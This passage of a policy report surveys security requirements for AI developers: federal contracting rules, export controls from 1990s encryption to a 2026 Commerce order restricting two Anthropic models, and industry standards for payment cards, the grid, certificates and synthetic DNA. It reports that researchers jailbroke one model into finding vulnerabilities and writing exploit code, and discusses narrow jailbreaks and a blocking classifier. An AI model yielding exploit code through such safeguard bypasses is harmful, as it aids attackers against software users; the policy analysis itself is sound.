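Authorized services can still fail badly. In 2023, hackers linked to China obtained a Microsoft signing key, which let them forge proof of identity, and used it to read the email of senior American officials. Microsoft's cloud email had been through the federal authorization process. Agencies could hardly drop Microsoft, because their daily work ran on its software. The threat to take business elsewhere is weak when the buyer depends on the supplier's products.

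### The limits of buying power

Security requirements in government contracts bind only companies that want to sell to the government, so none of these programs apply to developers without government customers or to foreign developers. Strict terms can also reduce the number of willing sellers, the concern that led to the CMMC suspension. Mitch and colleagues outline a FedRAMP-style authorization for AI developers that sell to federal agencies as one option, but note that overly strict requirements could deter developers from taking part.

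Security clearances take a long time to get. In 2018, more than 700,000 background investigations were pending. The backlog has since shrunk, but a Top Secret clearance has often taken more than six months, and a new employee cannot do classified work in the meantime unless the government grants interim access. A company in a fast-moving field may lose a candidate to a competitor that can put them to work the next day.

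Only US citizens can hold a personnel clearance, though the government makes narrow exceptions for foreigners with rare skills that a project needs. A shipyard can staff a submarine project with citizens, but AI developers recruit researchers from all over the world. A developer that adopted clearance rules for everyone with access to its models would have to move many of its experts to other work.

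The programs are also poorly suited to protecting model weights because they were designed to protect government information. GAO notes that the definition of controlled unclassified information excludes information a company keeps in its own systems, unless it came from an agency or the company created or holds it for one. If a developer trains a model at its own expense and sells the Pentagon access, the clause would therefore require it to protect the Pentagon's documents but would not normally cover the weights. Similarly, FedRAMP applies to the service that handles federal data, and the developer may keep its training systems outside the part that assessors examine.

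### AI in the 2026 defense act

The defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, is meant to fill this gap for AI that the military buys. Section 1513 directs the department to develop a framework of cybersecurity and physical security standards for AI, and to require contractors that develop, deploy, store or host AI for the department to follow it. The framework must address insider threats, tampering, supply chain weaknesses such as poisoned training data, and the theft of AI systems. It must also give the strongest protection to the most capable systems, which foreign spies are most likely to want. Section 1512 calls for a department-wide policy on the cybersecurity of the AI that the military itself uses.

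Congress wanted the framework to build on existing programs, including CMMC, and asked for a progress report by mid-June 2026. Four weeks after that date, the department suspended CMMC's second phase. The department's public description of the program after the suspension lists 15 requirements for Level 1 and 110 for Level 2. None is specific to AI, so the AI standards had evidently not become part of the certification program.

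The reform of CMMC could help or hinder security requirements for AI. Continuous checks would suit AI developers better than an assessment every three years, because their systems change every week. But the task force is instructed to lower barriers for suppliers, while section 1513 calls for the department to add requirements. The shortage of qualified assessors would also be worse for AI, because an assessor who can tell whether a parts maker locks its computers may not know how to judge whether a developer could stop a foreign intelligence service from copying a model.

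## Export controls, from cryptography to AI models

Export law applies to anyone who sends a controlled technology abroad, whoever paid to develop it. It therefore covers companies that never sell to the government and so are not bound by its contract terms. Cremean (2026) defines export controls as federal regulations that restrict the movement of goods, services, technology, information and money across borders. They work best on things that have to pass through a port. Software can leave the country without passing through one, which undermined American controls on encryption in the 1990s and complicated the controls on AI models in 2025 and 2026.

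### How an export control works

The State Department licenses American exports of weapons, and the Commerce Department licenses most exports of dual-use technology. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps a control list in the Export Administration Regulations, which the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 now authorizes. Each entry on the list has a code and describes an item, often with a numerical threshold. In 4E091, the code that once covered AI model weights, the 4 stands for computers and the E for technology.

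Whether an exporter needs a license depends on the item, the destination, the recipient and the intended use. A company might be able to ship the same machine to Canada without a license, to India only with one, and to Iran not at all. BIS can also require a single company to get a license for a particular item by sending it an is-informed letter. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that these letters are confidential. They need no public rulemaking, so BIS can act within hours.

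Engineers can also take technical knowledge abroad, so the regulations treat the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export. For example, if a chip company in Texas hires a Chinese citizen on a work visa, it needs a license before showing the employee any designs that would require a license for export to China. American citizens and permanent residents do not count as foreign persons.

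The regulations exempt most published information. A professor can teach a foreign student from a published textbook without a license, and scientists can generally share basic research that they intend to publish. The exemption protects free speech, and requiring a license for information that anyone can download would not prevent people from getting it.

Export law restricts what a company sends or shows to others, but it does not by itself require the company to protect against theft. It can serve as a security requirement only when the government makes good security a condition of an export license.

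### CoCom and the Wassenaar Arrangement

An export control achieves little if the buyer can get the same thing from another country. In 1949 the United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, to keep military technology from the Soviet bloc. It eventually had 17 members, made up of Japan, Australia and most of NATO. They agreed on common lists, and any member could veto another's request to sell a listed item to the bloc.

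CoCom had no founding treaty and relied on each government to police its own companies. In the early 1980s, Toshiba Machine of Japan and the Norwegian firm Kongsberg sold the Soviet Union milling machines and computer controls that could make quieter submarine propellers. Toshiba Machine had given Japanese officials a false description of the machines, and the sale became public only in 1987.

The members dissolved CoCom in 1994, after the Soviet Union collapsed. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, began work in 1996 and has 42 members, including Russia but not China. Its members agree on lists of weapons and dual-use items and tell each other about certain sales they have refused, but each government licenses its own exports, and the others cannot veto them. Adding an item requires every member's consent, so Russia can block additions. Since Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, the United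 States and several allies have introduced some controls outside the arrangement, including controls on quantum computers.

### Encryption on the munitions list

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The key is a number, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper might have to try. Governments were the main users during the Cold War, and the United States put encryption on its munitions list alongside tanks and missiles. The State Department decided whether to grant export licenses, with advice from the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications.

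By the early 1990s banks, software companies and private citizens wanted encryption too. The government allowed companies to export mass-market programs with 40-bit keys, which have about 1.1 trillion possible values. Netscape offered its web browser in two versions, with 128-bit keys for Americans and 40-bit keys for everyone else. The American version had about 300 trillion trillion times as many possible keys. In August 1995 the French computer scientist Damien Doligez broke a message from the export version in eight days, using about 120 workstations and a few larger machines.

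Strong encryption was already spreading abroad. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, had released a free encryption program called PGP, and copies soon reached other countries over the internet. The federal government investigated Zimmermann for about three years and dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him. By then MIT Press had published PGP's source code as a book, which anyone could legally ship overseas. Volunteers in Europe later scanned the printed source code of a newer version and rebuilt the program from it.

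Officials found it hard to draw a sensible line between books and software. In 1994 the engineer Phil Karn asked the State Department about a cryptography textbook with source code printed in the back. The department said Karn could export the book freely, but that a floppy disk containing the same code was a munition.

Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley who had designed an encryption method called Snuffle, brought the most important lawsuit. In 1992 he asked the State Department whether publishing it required a license, and the department said yes. He sued in 1995. A federal judge ruled that source code is speech and that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint, and in May 1999 a panel of the appeals court agreed, two to one. That September the court withdrew that opinion so that a larger group of its judges could rehear the case. The government then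 changed its rules, and the larger group never decided the case.

The government relaxed its controls on encryption in stages. In November 1996 President Clinton ordered commercial encryption moved from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's list. Companies could export products with 56-bit keys for two years if they promised to develop "key recovery", a way for the authorities to obtain the keys. In July 1998 a civil liberties group showed that 56-bit keys gave little protection by building a machine, for less than $250,000, that found one in under three days. Under new rules in January 2000, companies could sell encryption of any strength to most foreign customers after a single technical review. People who posted source code publicly only had to notify the government.

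### The argument over foreign availability

Software companies argued that the controls gave business to foreign competitors without keeping encryption from anyone. In 1999, researchers led by George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. At least 167 of these used strong encryption, and a criminal or a foreign army could buy them.

Officials replied that a product's existence does not mean many people use it. A few careful targets might seek out a Swiss add-on, but most would use whatever came with their computer, and Microsoft could put strong encryption on computers worldwide. An intelligence agency gains from each year in which most traffic stays readable. By that standard, the controls may have worked for most of the 1990s, but the evidence would be in the NSA's secret files, so outsiders cannot judge how much the delay helped.

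The harm from the cryptography controls is easier to see. Many companies did not want to maintain two versions of a product, so they sold the weak export version to Americans too. Some of the weak encryption remained after the rules ended. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted the old export-grade keys, and that an attacker could trick some browsers into using them.

Encryption was hard to control through export rules because it was easy to copy and a trained mathematician could rebuild it from published ideas. Model weights are just as easy to copy, but published ideas aren't enough to rebuild a frontier model, because training one takes large numbers of scarce chips. Export controls on weights are therefore more likely to work than those on encryption were, provided that the weights stay secret and foreign developers have nothing as good.

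### The 2025 control on model weights

In January 2025, during the last week of the Biden administration, BIS published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. Most of the rule concerned chips, but it also created export control entry 4E091. According to Faegre Drinker (2025), the entry covered closed-weight models, whose developers keep the weights private, if they were trained with more than 10^26 computational operations. That takes roughly 32,000 Nvidia H100s, a standard AI chip from 2022, running for three months at 40% of their rated speed. Exporting the weights of these models to any country would have required a license, with exceptions for companies based in the United States and a group of close allies.

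BIS exempted open-weight models because it judged that, at the time, the benefits of publishing them outweighed the risks. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open one, because a buyer who was denied the closed model could download the open one instead. The threshold for controlling closed models would therefore have depended on which models developers, including those in China, chose to publish.

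The rule could also apply to weights that foreign developers trained abroad on chips made with American technology. It gave American cloud companies a list of warning signs, such as when a foreign company's subsidiary trained an advanced model on rented computers and took the finished weights away.

According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the rule aimed to give advanced American models and large chip clusters to those willing to accept certain safety and security measures. An operator of data centers abroad could apply for standing permission to receive chips in bulk, instead of a license for each shipment. In return, it had to meet conditions that included the FedRAMP High standard for cloud security. The United States could impose security requirements on data centers outside its territory because the operators wanted American chips.

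The AI Diffusion Rule was never tested. According to GAO, companies had to comply with most of it by May 15, 2025, but the Trump administration announced two days earlier that it would withdraw the rule. Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025) reported that Commerce said the rule would have "stifled American innovation", burdened companies and harmed diplomatic relations. Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told enforcement officials not to enforce it.

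The text nevertheless stayed in the regulations for another 18 months. Pillsbury describes companies deciding for themselves how risky it was to disregard it. BIS formally rescinded it in November 2026 in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which confirms that the agency never enforced it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the new rule also removed entry 4E091. The government therefore had no working control designed for restricting an AI model when it wanted to do so in June 2026.

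### The directive of June 2026

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Anthropic says this model is better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against such use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted organizations for defending computer systems.

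Researchers at Amazon found a way to get past some of Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), their prompts led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The government learned of the researchers' report.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required a license before foreign nationals anywhere, including those on Anthropic's own staff, could access either model. According to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026), Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. The order took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

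The next day, a US official confirmed that Commerce had sent the letter (Bloomberg, *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). On June 14, a senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in handling the vulnerabilities (Lawrence, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, 2026). Bloomberg published the letter on June 16.

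Two days later, four House members, two from each party, sent Lutnick a dozen questions in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked whether other models had the same abilities, whether the department had first given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem, and what would persuade the department to lift the order. On June 23, Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order.

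On June 26, Lutnick sent a second letter that allowed a list of approved organizations and their foreign employees to use Mythos 5, and restored access for Anthropic's own foreign staff. The controls on Fable 5 remained in place. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The same day, OpenAI limited a new model to selected partners at the government's request.

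A third letter, on June 30, removed the license requirement for both models, and public access to Fable 5 resumed on July 1. Commerce reserved the right to restore the requirement if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed, Baran (2026) reports in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Legion LegalTech then dropped its suit, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, so no court ruled on whether the order was lawful.

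### The government's reasons and Anthropic's objections

The administration said that Amazon had raised a serious concern and that Anthropic had not taken it seriously. At a House hearing in July, Kessler denied that the order was based on a phone call and said it was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. S&P Global (2026) reported that Kessler also acknowledged that other departments had not reviewed the order, because is-informed letters do not require such a review.

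In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic called the finding a narrow jailbreak, a way past the safeguards that unlocks one specific behavior. It said nobody had found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of harmful abilities, and that no developer can currently prevent every narrow one. It argued that if a narrow jailbreak justified recalling a model, no company could release new models. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a clear and fair process set out in statute.

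It also made the argument about foreign availability that software companies had made in the 1990s. Every other model Anthropic tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. One was Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot. If those results are right, withholding Fable 5 did not keep this particular ability from China's military.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, although other researchers could easily check it. The tests show only that the outputs in Amazon's report were not dangerous in themselves. Officials may also have feared that a similar method would unlock the model's much stronger underlying abilities. Anthropic says the method gave no access to those abilities. The government has not published its own evaluation, so outsiders cannot compare it with Anthropic's.

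Anthropic agreed to train a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. It stops the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks more harmless programming requests. The company made four broader commitments to the government:

- It will give officials early access to models that materially advance abilities relevant to national security, so that they can test the models and safeguards before release.
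- It will investigate serious jailbreaks and misuse quickly and report them.
- It will provide staff and computing power for joint research.
- It will help develop a voluntary security and testing standard for the whole industry.

None of the four names a specific measure against the theft of weights. The dispute was about what customers could make the model do.

*Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, argues that the reversal showed how hard the restriction was to sustain while comparable abilities remained available elsewhere. The timing is at least as consistent with Commerce lifting the order because of Anthropic's promises, which came first and which Commerce cited as a reason. The order probably did little in 18 days to keep the model from foreign militaries, but it gave the government a great deal of bargaining power.

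### Whether access to a model is an export

Lutnick's letter cited two legal grounds. The first was a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The second was a regulation, section 744.22, that lets BIS require a license when an item might go to military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

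Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) finds some factual support for the second ground in the models' reported cyberattack capabilities. But the regulation concerns particular countries, and the law firm knew of no precedent for using it to restrict every foreigner in the world, as this order did. On the first ground, the four House members pointed out that the act calls for consultation among departments and public notice before the government controls an emerging technology, and asked whether Commerce had done either.

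It is unclear whether using a model over the internet counts as exporting it, because the user receives only answers and the weights stay on the developer's computers. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, BIS said that letting foreigners use software remotely is not an export if they do not receive the software or its source code. Congress was considering a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that some lawmakers thought BIS lacked that power.

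Commerce could respond that a model's answers leak technology through distillation, in which a developer asks someone else's model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese companies of doing this to Claude. The Harvard Law Review essay considers the argument weak, because BIS has said that merely potential access to technology is not a release. The rules for ordinary software are similar. Showing a foreigner source code in the United States is a deemed export, but giving the same person the finished program is not, even though an expert could, with much work, reconstruct the code from the program.

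The essay credits the law professor Alan Rozenshtein with a theory that avoids some of these problems. A single answer might be controlled technology if it contains information needed to develop a controlled item, and the user clearly receives the answer. For example, if a foreign customer got a model to explain how to build a controlled missile part, the developer might have exported that explanation. But this theory would support controlling particular answers, while the letter restricted two whole models.

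The exemption for published information is another problem for the government. There was an export only if people who used Fable 5 received the technology, but if everyone who used it did, Anthropic had arguably made the technology public on June 9. The government could reply that publication means making something available without limits on passing it on, and that customers could not pass on a model they never had. That reply is reasonable, but in making it the government would come close to conceding that customers received no technology.

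Export law applies much more clearly to an employee who can copy a model's weights. According to the essay, such access is probably a release of technology. BIS could therefore regulate which foreign staff may handle the weights with far less legal risk than it took in June. Such a rule would address theft by insiders more directly, but it would need an entry on the control list and would burden companies that recruit worldwide.

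### Deemed exports and a mass public

Deemed export rules suit a company that can identify the people it deals with. A chip maker can check the papers of 50 engineers and apply for licenses for the three who need them. Anthropic was dealing with hundreds of millions of people, and an online account does not normally record the holder's citizenship. A user's location is a poor substitute for citizenship, because the order covered a Canadian in Chicago but not an American in Toronto.

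Even a nationality check that was wrong for only one user in a thousand would make 200,000 errors on a service with 200 million users. Anthropic would have risked penalties each time it let in the wrong person, so shutting everyone out was its safest choice. Americans, including those who defend American networks, therefore lost access to the models under a rule about foreigners. More than 100 cybersecurity researchers objected publicly.

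The developer also cannot see everyone who uses the model through an account. A company may build the model into its sales software or let automated agents send it requests. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised businesses to trace all such connections, because a foreign employee might be using a controlled model without knowing it. A hospital would have had the same problem as a defense contractor if it employed a Filipino nurse and had a program that sent notes to Fable 5.

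The partial release of June 26 avoided this difficulty by naming the organizations that could have access instead of the individuals who could not. This is practical for a few hundred companies that officials can vet one by one, but not for a product meant for everyone. Organizations left off the list also have little way to challenge the decision.

The case also affects companies that never receive such a letter. When Representative Ami Bera asked how the government could make the next developer cooperate, Kessler answered that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal". Executive Order 14409, signed on June 2, had created a voluntary process for showing new models to the government before release, but the threat of a letter makes it harder for developers to decline. Representative Gregory Meeks objected that private letters to individual companies were replacing transparent rules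 that apply equally to all. The R Street Institute's *Model Panic* argues that the shutdown revealed a "kill switch" and helped Chinese developers whose open models nobody can turn off. That is plausible, since a foreign hospital or bank has good reason to avoid software that another government can disable overnight, but 18 days is too short to measure the effect.

### What export law can do about open weights

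An order like the one of June 12 could not cut off access to a model whose weights were already public. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, and that export controls can still work, but only if applied at the right chokepoints.

The government can stop an American model from spreading only before it is published. Congress or BIS could require a license to publish, but the rules would have to drop their exemption for published information. The government would also face Bernstein's argument again, and whether weights count as speech is still unsettled. A milder measure would require developers to check everyone who downloads a model. Just Security objects that this would destroy what makes open models open, while doing little about misuse inside the United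 States. The checks would also fail as soon as one approved user posted a copy.

American law has even less power over models that Chinese companies publish. In 2026, according to an article in Tech Policy Press, some officials suggested that they might restrict Chinese open models in retaliation for alleged distillation of American ones. The government could try to stop American companies from using such models, but that is closer to an import ban than an export control, and it would not remove the models from servers abroad. The article calls banning open models a terrible idea, but argues that their developers should have to reduce foreseeable risks.

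Chips are a more promising chokepoint, because people cannot copy them and few companies can make the best ones. Chinese companies that could not buy advanced American chips had been able to rent them in data centers in other countries. Under the BIS rule of November 2026, anyone who supplies such chips to a data center needs a license if they know that it will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. Rules like this one can slow the training of new Chinese models, but they do not affect anything already published.

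The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 of them. At 40% of their rated speed, 760 H100s would need more than ten years to perform the 10^26 operations that defined a controlled model under the 2025 rule. A company that stayed below the limit could still run existing models and train small ones. But it could get around the limit by renting from several unconnected data centers, and better training methods keep reducing the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability. The limit also doesn't cover chips that China makes for itself.

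## Security standards run by industries

Companies sometimes set security rules for one another even when no law requires it. Card networks set them for shops that take cards, and browser makers set them for the firms that issue website certificates. Electric utilities write their own standards, but in the United States a federal law makes them binding. Makers of synthetic DNA began with a voluntary agreement, which the US government has started to back with conditions on research funding. A private body cannot prosecute a company for ignoring its rules, so the rules are only as strong as the other consequences it can impose.

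### Payment cards

When thieves use card numbers stolen from a shop's computers, the banks that issued the cards bear much of the loss. In 2004 the big card networks, including Visa and Mastercard, merged their separate security rules into the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), which is now maintained by a council they founded in 2006. The standard has 12 main requirements, such as encrypting card data sent over the internet, limiting access to staff who need it, and testing systems regularly. It applies to every business that handles card data, whatever its size.

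Merchants fall into levels by how many card payments they take. Visa, for example, puts those with more than six million Visa payments a year in Level 1. These merchants need a full assessment every year, usually by an outside firm that the council has qualified. Most small merchants only fill in a questionnaire about their own security.

The PCI Security Standards Council describes itself as "not involved with the enforcement of compliance" (*Council CTO on Verizon's 2018 Payment Security Report*). The card networks enforce the standards through contracts. A merchant that accepts cards has a contract with a bank, which has a contract with the network. If the merchant loses card data, the network charges the bank, and the bank recovers the money from the merchant. After hackers broke into the systems of the shoe retailer Genesco in 2010, Visa charged Genesco's two banks about $13.3 million.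 The banks collected the money from Genesco, which sued Visa to recover it.

The card networks can also bar a company from handling their cards. In 2005 a break-in at CardSystems Solutions, which processed payments for merchants, exposed up to 40 million card accounts. An assessor had approved the company's security the year before, but it had stored data that the rules required it to delete. Visa and American Express announced they would stop letting it handle their cards, and another payments company bought it within months.

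The best long-run figures on compliance come from Verizon, a telecommunications company whose consultants assess businesses against the standard. Verizon measures the share of businesses that have every requirement in place at an interim check, some months before the final yearly assessment. That share was 7.5% in 2012 and 11.1% in 2013, according to eWeek's *PCI DSS Compliance Is Low but Shows Improvement* (2014). Verizon's *2024 Payment Security Report* (2024) shows that it peaked at 55.4% in 2016, dropped to 27.9% in 2019, recovered to 43.4% in 2020 and then fell every year, reaching 14.3% in 2023. Nearly all these businesses had passed an earlier assessment, so many had evidently let some measures lapse afterwards.

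Full compliance is a strict test because a business fails it with a single lapse. The average business was missing only 4.5% of the required measures in 2023, compared with 6.8% in 2015, when almost half of businesses complied fully. The 2023 sample also seems to have been small, since the published percentages fit a group of 63 businesses, nine of which complied fully. Verizon partly attributes the 2023 fall in full compliance to the work of moving to a new version of the standard.

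It is harder to tell whether the standard prevents theft. Verizon's *80 Percent of Businesses Fail Interim PCI Compliance Assessment* reports that none of the breached companies it had studied was fully compliant at the time of the breach. But most companies that had not been breached were not fully compliant either, and investigators who know a breach occurred are likely to find a lapse somewhere.

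### Electricity

Utilities formed the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) in 1968 to agree on standards for running the grid, but they could ignore the standards without penalty. On August 14, 2003, power lines in Ohio touched overgrown trees, an alarm system failed, and about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. American and Canadian investigators found that companies had violated several NERC standards and recommended making the standards mandatory.

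Congress did so in the Energy Policy Act of 2005. Although the blackout was an accident, the act also covers cybersecurity. It had the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) choose an organization to write and enforce the standards, and FERC chose NERC. Drafting teams from the industry write each standard, utilities and other users of the grid vote on it, and FERC then approves it or sends it back. The first standards became binding in 2007. Regional bodies working under NERC audit the utilities.

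FERC cannot write a standard, but it can order NERC to produce one. In April 2013, gunmen shot at the Metcalf substation near San Jose, California, and knocked out 17 transformers. In March 2014, FERC gave NERC 90 days to propose a standard for protecting critical substations from physical attack, and NERC met the deadline. Without the order, NERC might have taken much longer, because the industry votes on its own standards.

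The act originally allowed fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation. In January 2019 NERC announced a $10 million settlement with a utility over 127 violations of its security standards. NERC classed 13 of the violations as serious. The previous record settlement was $2.7 million, according to Steptoe's *As Cyberattacks Loom, So Does Regulators' Increased Scrutiny of Utilities' Cybersecurity Systems*. CIO Dive reported that the causes included poor oversight by managers and inadequate training, and that whether hackers ever got in was unclear.

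NERC left the utility's name out of the public documents, but within a week *Duke agreed to pay record fine for lax security* (Sobczak and Behr, 2019) identified it as Duke Energy, based on industry sources. Duke's revenue in 2018 was about $24.5 billion, so the company took in the amount of the fine in less than four hours. The settlement also required Duke to fix the violations, which may have cost more than the fine. Withholding names keeps attackers from getting a list of weak targets, but it also spares the company much of the embarrassment that might make a small fine effective.

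Duke had reported most of the violations itself. NERC's *Notice of Penalty* (2019) describes another unnamed company that found all ten of its violations while preparing for an audit, then reported them. Expecting an audit therefore seems to make companies look for their own violations, which defense contractors had much less reason to do when almost nobody checked them.

### Website certificates

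When someone opens a bank's website, the browser has to check that the site really belongs to the bank. The site presents a certificate, a small file that links its name to an encryption key. A company called a certificate authority signs the file with its own secret key to vouch for it. Every browser relies on a list of trusted authorities. Anyone who can sign with the key of a listed authority can impersonate almost any website, including sites that have never dealt with that authority.

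A certificate authority's signing key is a number that fits in a few lines of text. A thief can copy it without disturbing the original, the authority may not notice, and most of the harm falls on people who use the web. The same is true of model weights, so certificate authorities are a close private-sector parallel to AI developers. But browser makers can block a stolen key once they learn of the theft, whereas nobody can disable stolen weights. A signing key also does one simple job and fits inside a single sealed device, while a frontier model has to run on many chips at once.

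Browser makers and certificate authorities agree on common rules in a group called the CA/Browser Forum, and each browser maker adds its own. Under these rules, an authority keeps its signing keys in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that signs files internally without revealing the key. The most valuable keys are the root keys, which browsers trust directly. An authority uses a root key only to approve a few intermediate keys, which it uses for daily signing, so it can keep the root key disconnected from any network.

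Using a root key also takes more than one person. For example, an authority might give smartcards to five employees and set the module to work only when any three insert their cards. A corrupt employee would then need two accomplices, but the authority could still use the key if two cardholders were ill. The authority pays outside auditors to check these arrangements every year and report to the browser makers.

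DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, had passed its audits when a hacker broke into its network in June 2011. The hacker created more than 500 false certificates, according to IEEE Spectrum's *DigiNotar Certificate Authority Breach Crashes e-Government in the Netherlands*. *Operation Black Tulip*, an analysis by the EU cybersecurity agency ENISA, reports that someone used false certificates for almost two months to spy on email and web browsing in Iran.

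DigiNotar kept its keys in a hardware security module, and staff had to insert a smartcard to activate each key. Fox-IT, which investigated the break-in, concluded that a hacker who controlled the servers could use the keys only if they were already active (CIO's *One year after DigiNotar breach, Fox-IT details extent of compromise*). But DigiNotar could produce almost no records of when staff had used the cards. Secure hardware can prevent the theft of a key without preventing its misuse, because a module with an active key signs whatever an authorized server sends it. The hacker therefore had no need to copy a key. The servers also stored their own activity logs, so the hacker could alter them (Threatpost's *Final Report on DigiNotar Hack Shows Total Compromise of CA Servers*).

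DigiNotar discovered some of the false certificates in July and canceled them without telling the browser makers. The attack became public at the end of August. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, then removed DigiNotar permanently. Its *DigiNotar Removal Follow Up* (2011) gives three reasons: the company had kept quiet, nobody knew how many false certificates existed, and attackers were already using them. At the Dutch government's request, Mozilla at first spared the certificates that DigiNotar issued for government websites. It dropped this exception a few days later, after the government audited the company and changed its mind. Microsoft and Google also removed DigiNotar, and the company went bankrupt within about three weeks of the attack becoming public.

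Earlier that year, another authority, Comodo, had also issued false certificates after a break-in. Mozilla blocked those certificates but continued to trust Comodo because the company had contained the problem and reported it immediately. Treating the two companies differently gives authorities good reason to admit breaches, which they would have reason to hide if Mozilla removed every authority that had one.

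### Synthetic DNA

Biologists order DNA online from companies that build it to specification. EBRC's *Strengthening a Safe and Secure Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Ecosystem* (2025) says that short pieces can arrive within 24 hours and gene-length pieces in about a week. A skilled person could assemble a dangerous virus from such pieces.

In 2009 a group of DNA manufacturers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. Its members agree to compare orders with a database of dangerous sequences and to check that customers are legitimate. The US health department issued similar voluntary guidance in 2010. But companies largely vouched for their own compliance, and manufacturers did not have to join the consortium.

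With the FBI's approval, a team led by the biologist Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested the system by ordering fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, which killed more than 50 million people, from 38 companies. Esvelt (2024) told a Senate committee that 36 of them shipped the fragments. One test with one virus does not establish a general failure rate, but a criminal needs only one careless supplier.

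Better screening software is available. Horvitz (2026), in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, tested four recently updated programs on fragments of DNA that code for dangerous proteins redesigned by AI. Two reliably detected fragments as short as 50 nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code), and the other two improved after further upgrades. Horvitz concludes that screening will need new methods as AI design improves. For now, though, the failures in Esvelt's test probably had more to do with how companies screened than with the limits of the software.

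*How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain*, a paper by the Washington think tank IFP, estimates that about 80% of commercial DNA suppliers would have to screen their orders to reduce the risk meaningfully. This assumes that criminals cannot tell which suppliers screen, so four out of five attempts would reach a company that might refuse the order and alert the police. Screening by 80% of suppliers would offer little protection if criminals learned which companies do not screen. IFP concludes that two decades of voluntary measures have not achieved enough coverage.

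In April 2024, the White House issued a framework that made screening a condition of federal research funding for the first time. President Trump rescinded the order behind it in January 2025, and in May told the White House science office to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. More than 400 days later, Senator Ossoff (2026) wrote to ask whether the office had done so.

The replacement came on November 5, 2026. The nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) sets out the terms in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA from approved suppliers. Those suppliers must verify their customers and submit every order of 50 nucleotides or more to a screener that NIST has tested. The policy also covers benchtop synthesizers, which make DNA in the buyer's own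 laboratory. New synthesizers must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorized, with limited exceptions for offline use. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose their funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

The rules take full effect in October 2027. They do not cover privately funded buyers, so a supplier that serves only those buyers has little reason to pay for screening. According to the policy's preamble, responsible companies have had to compete with ones that skip safeguards. Major American manufacturers have therefore endorsed legislation for the whole US market. Bills in both houses of Congress would extend screening beyond federally funded research. Bergeson & Campbell's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* describes the Senate version, which would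 direct the Commerce Department to require screening by gene synthesis providers.

*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese news report, reports cautiously favorable expert reactions to new US rules on synthetic DNA. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that NIST would get the money to do so much work so quickly. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that benchtop machines already in laboratories remain open to misuse, because the policy encourages manufacturers to buy them back but does not require it.

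### Exclusion from the market

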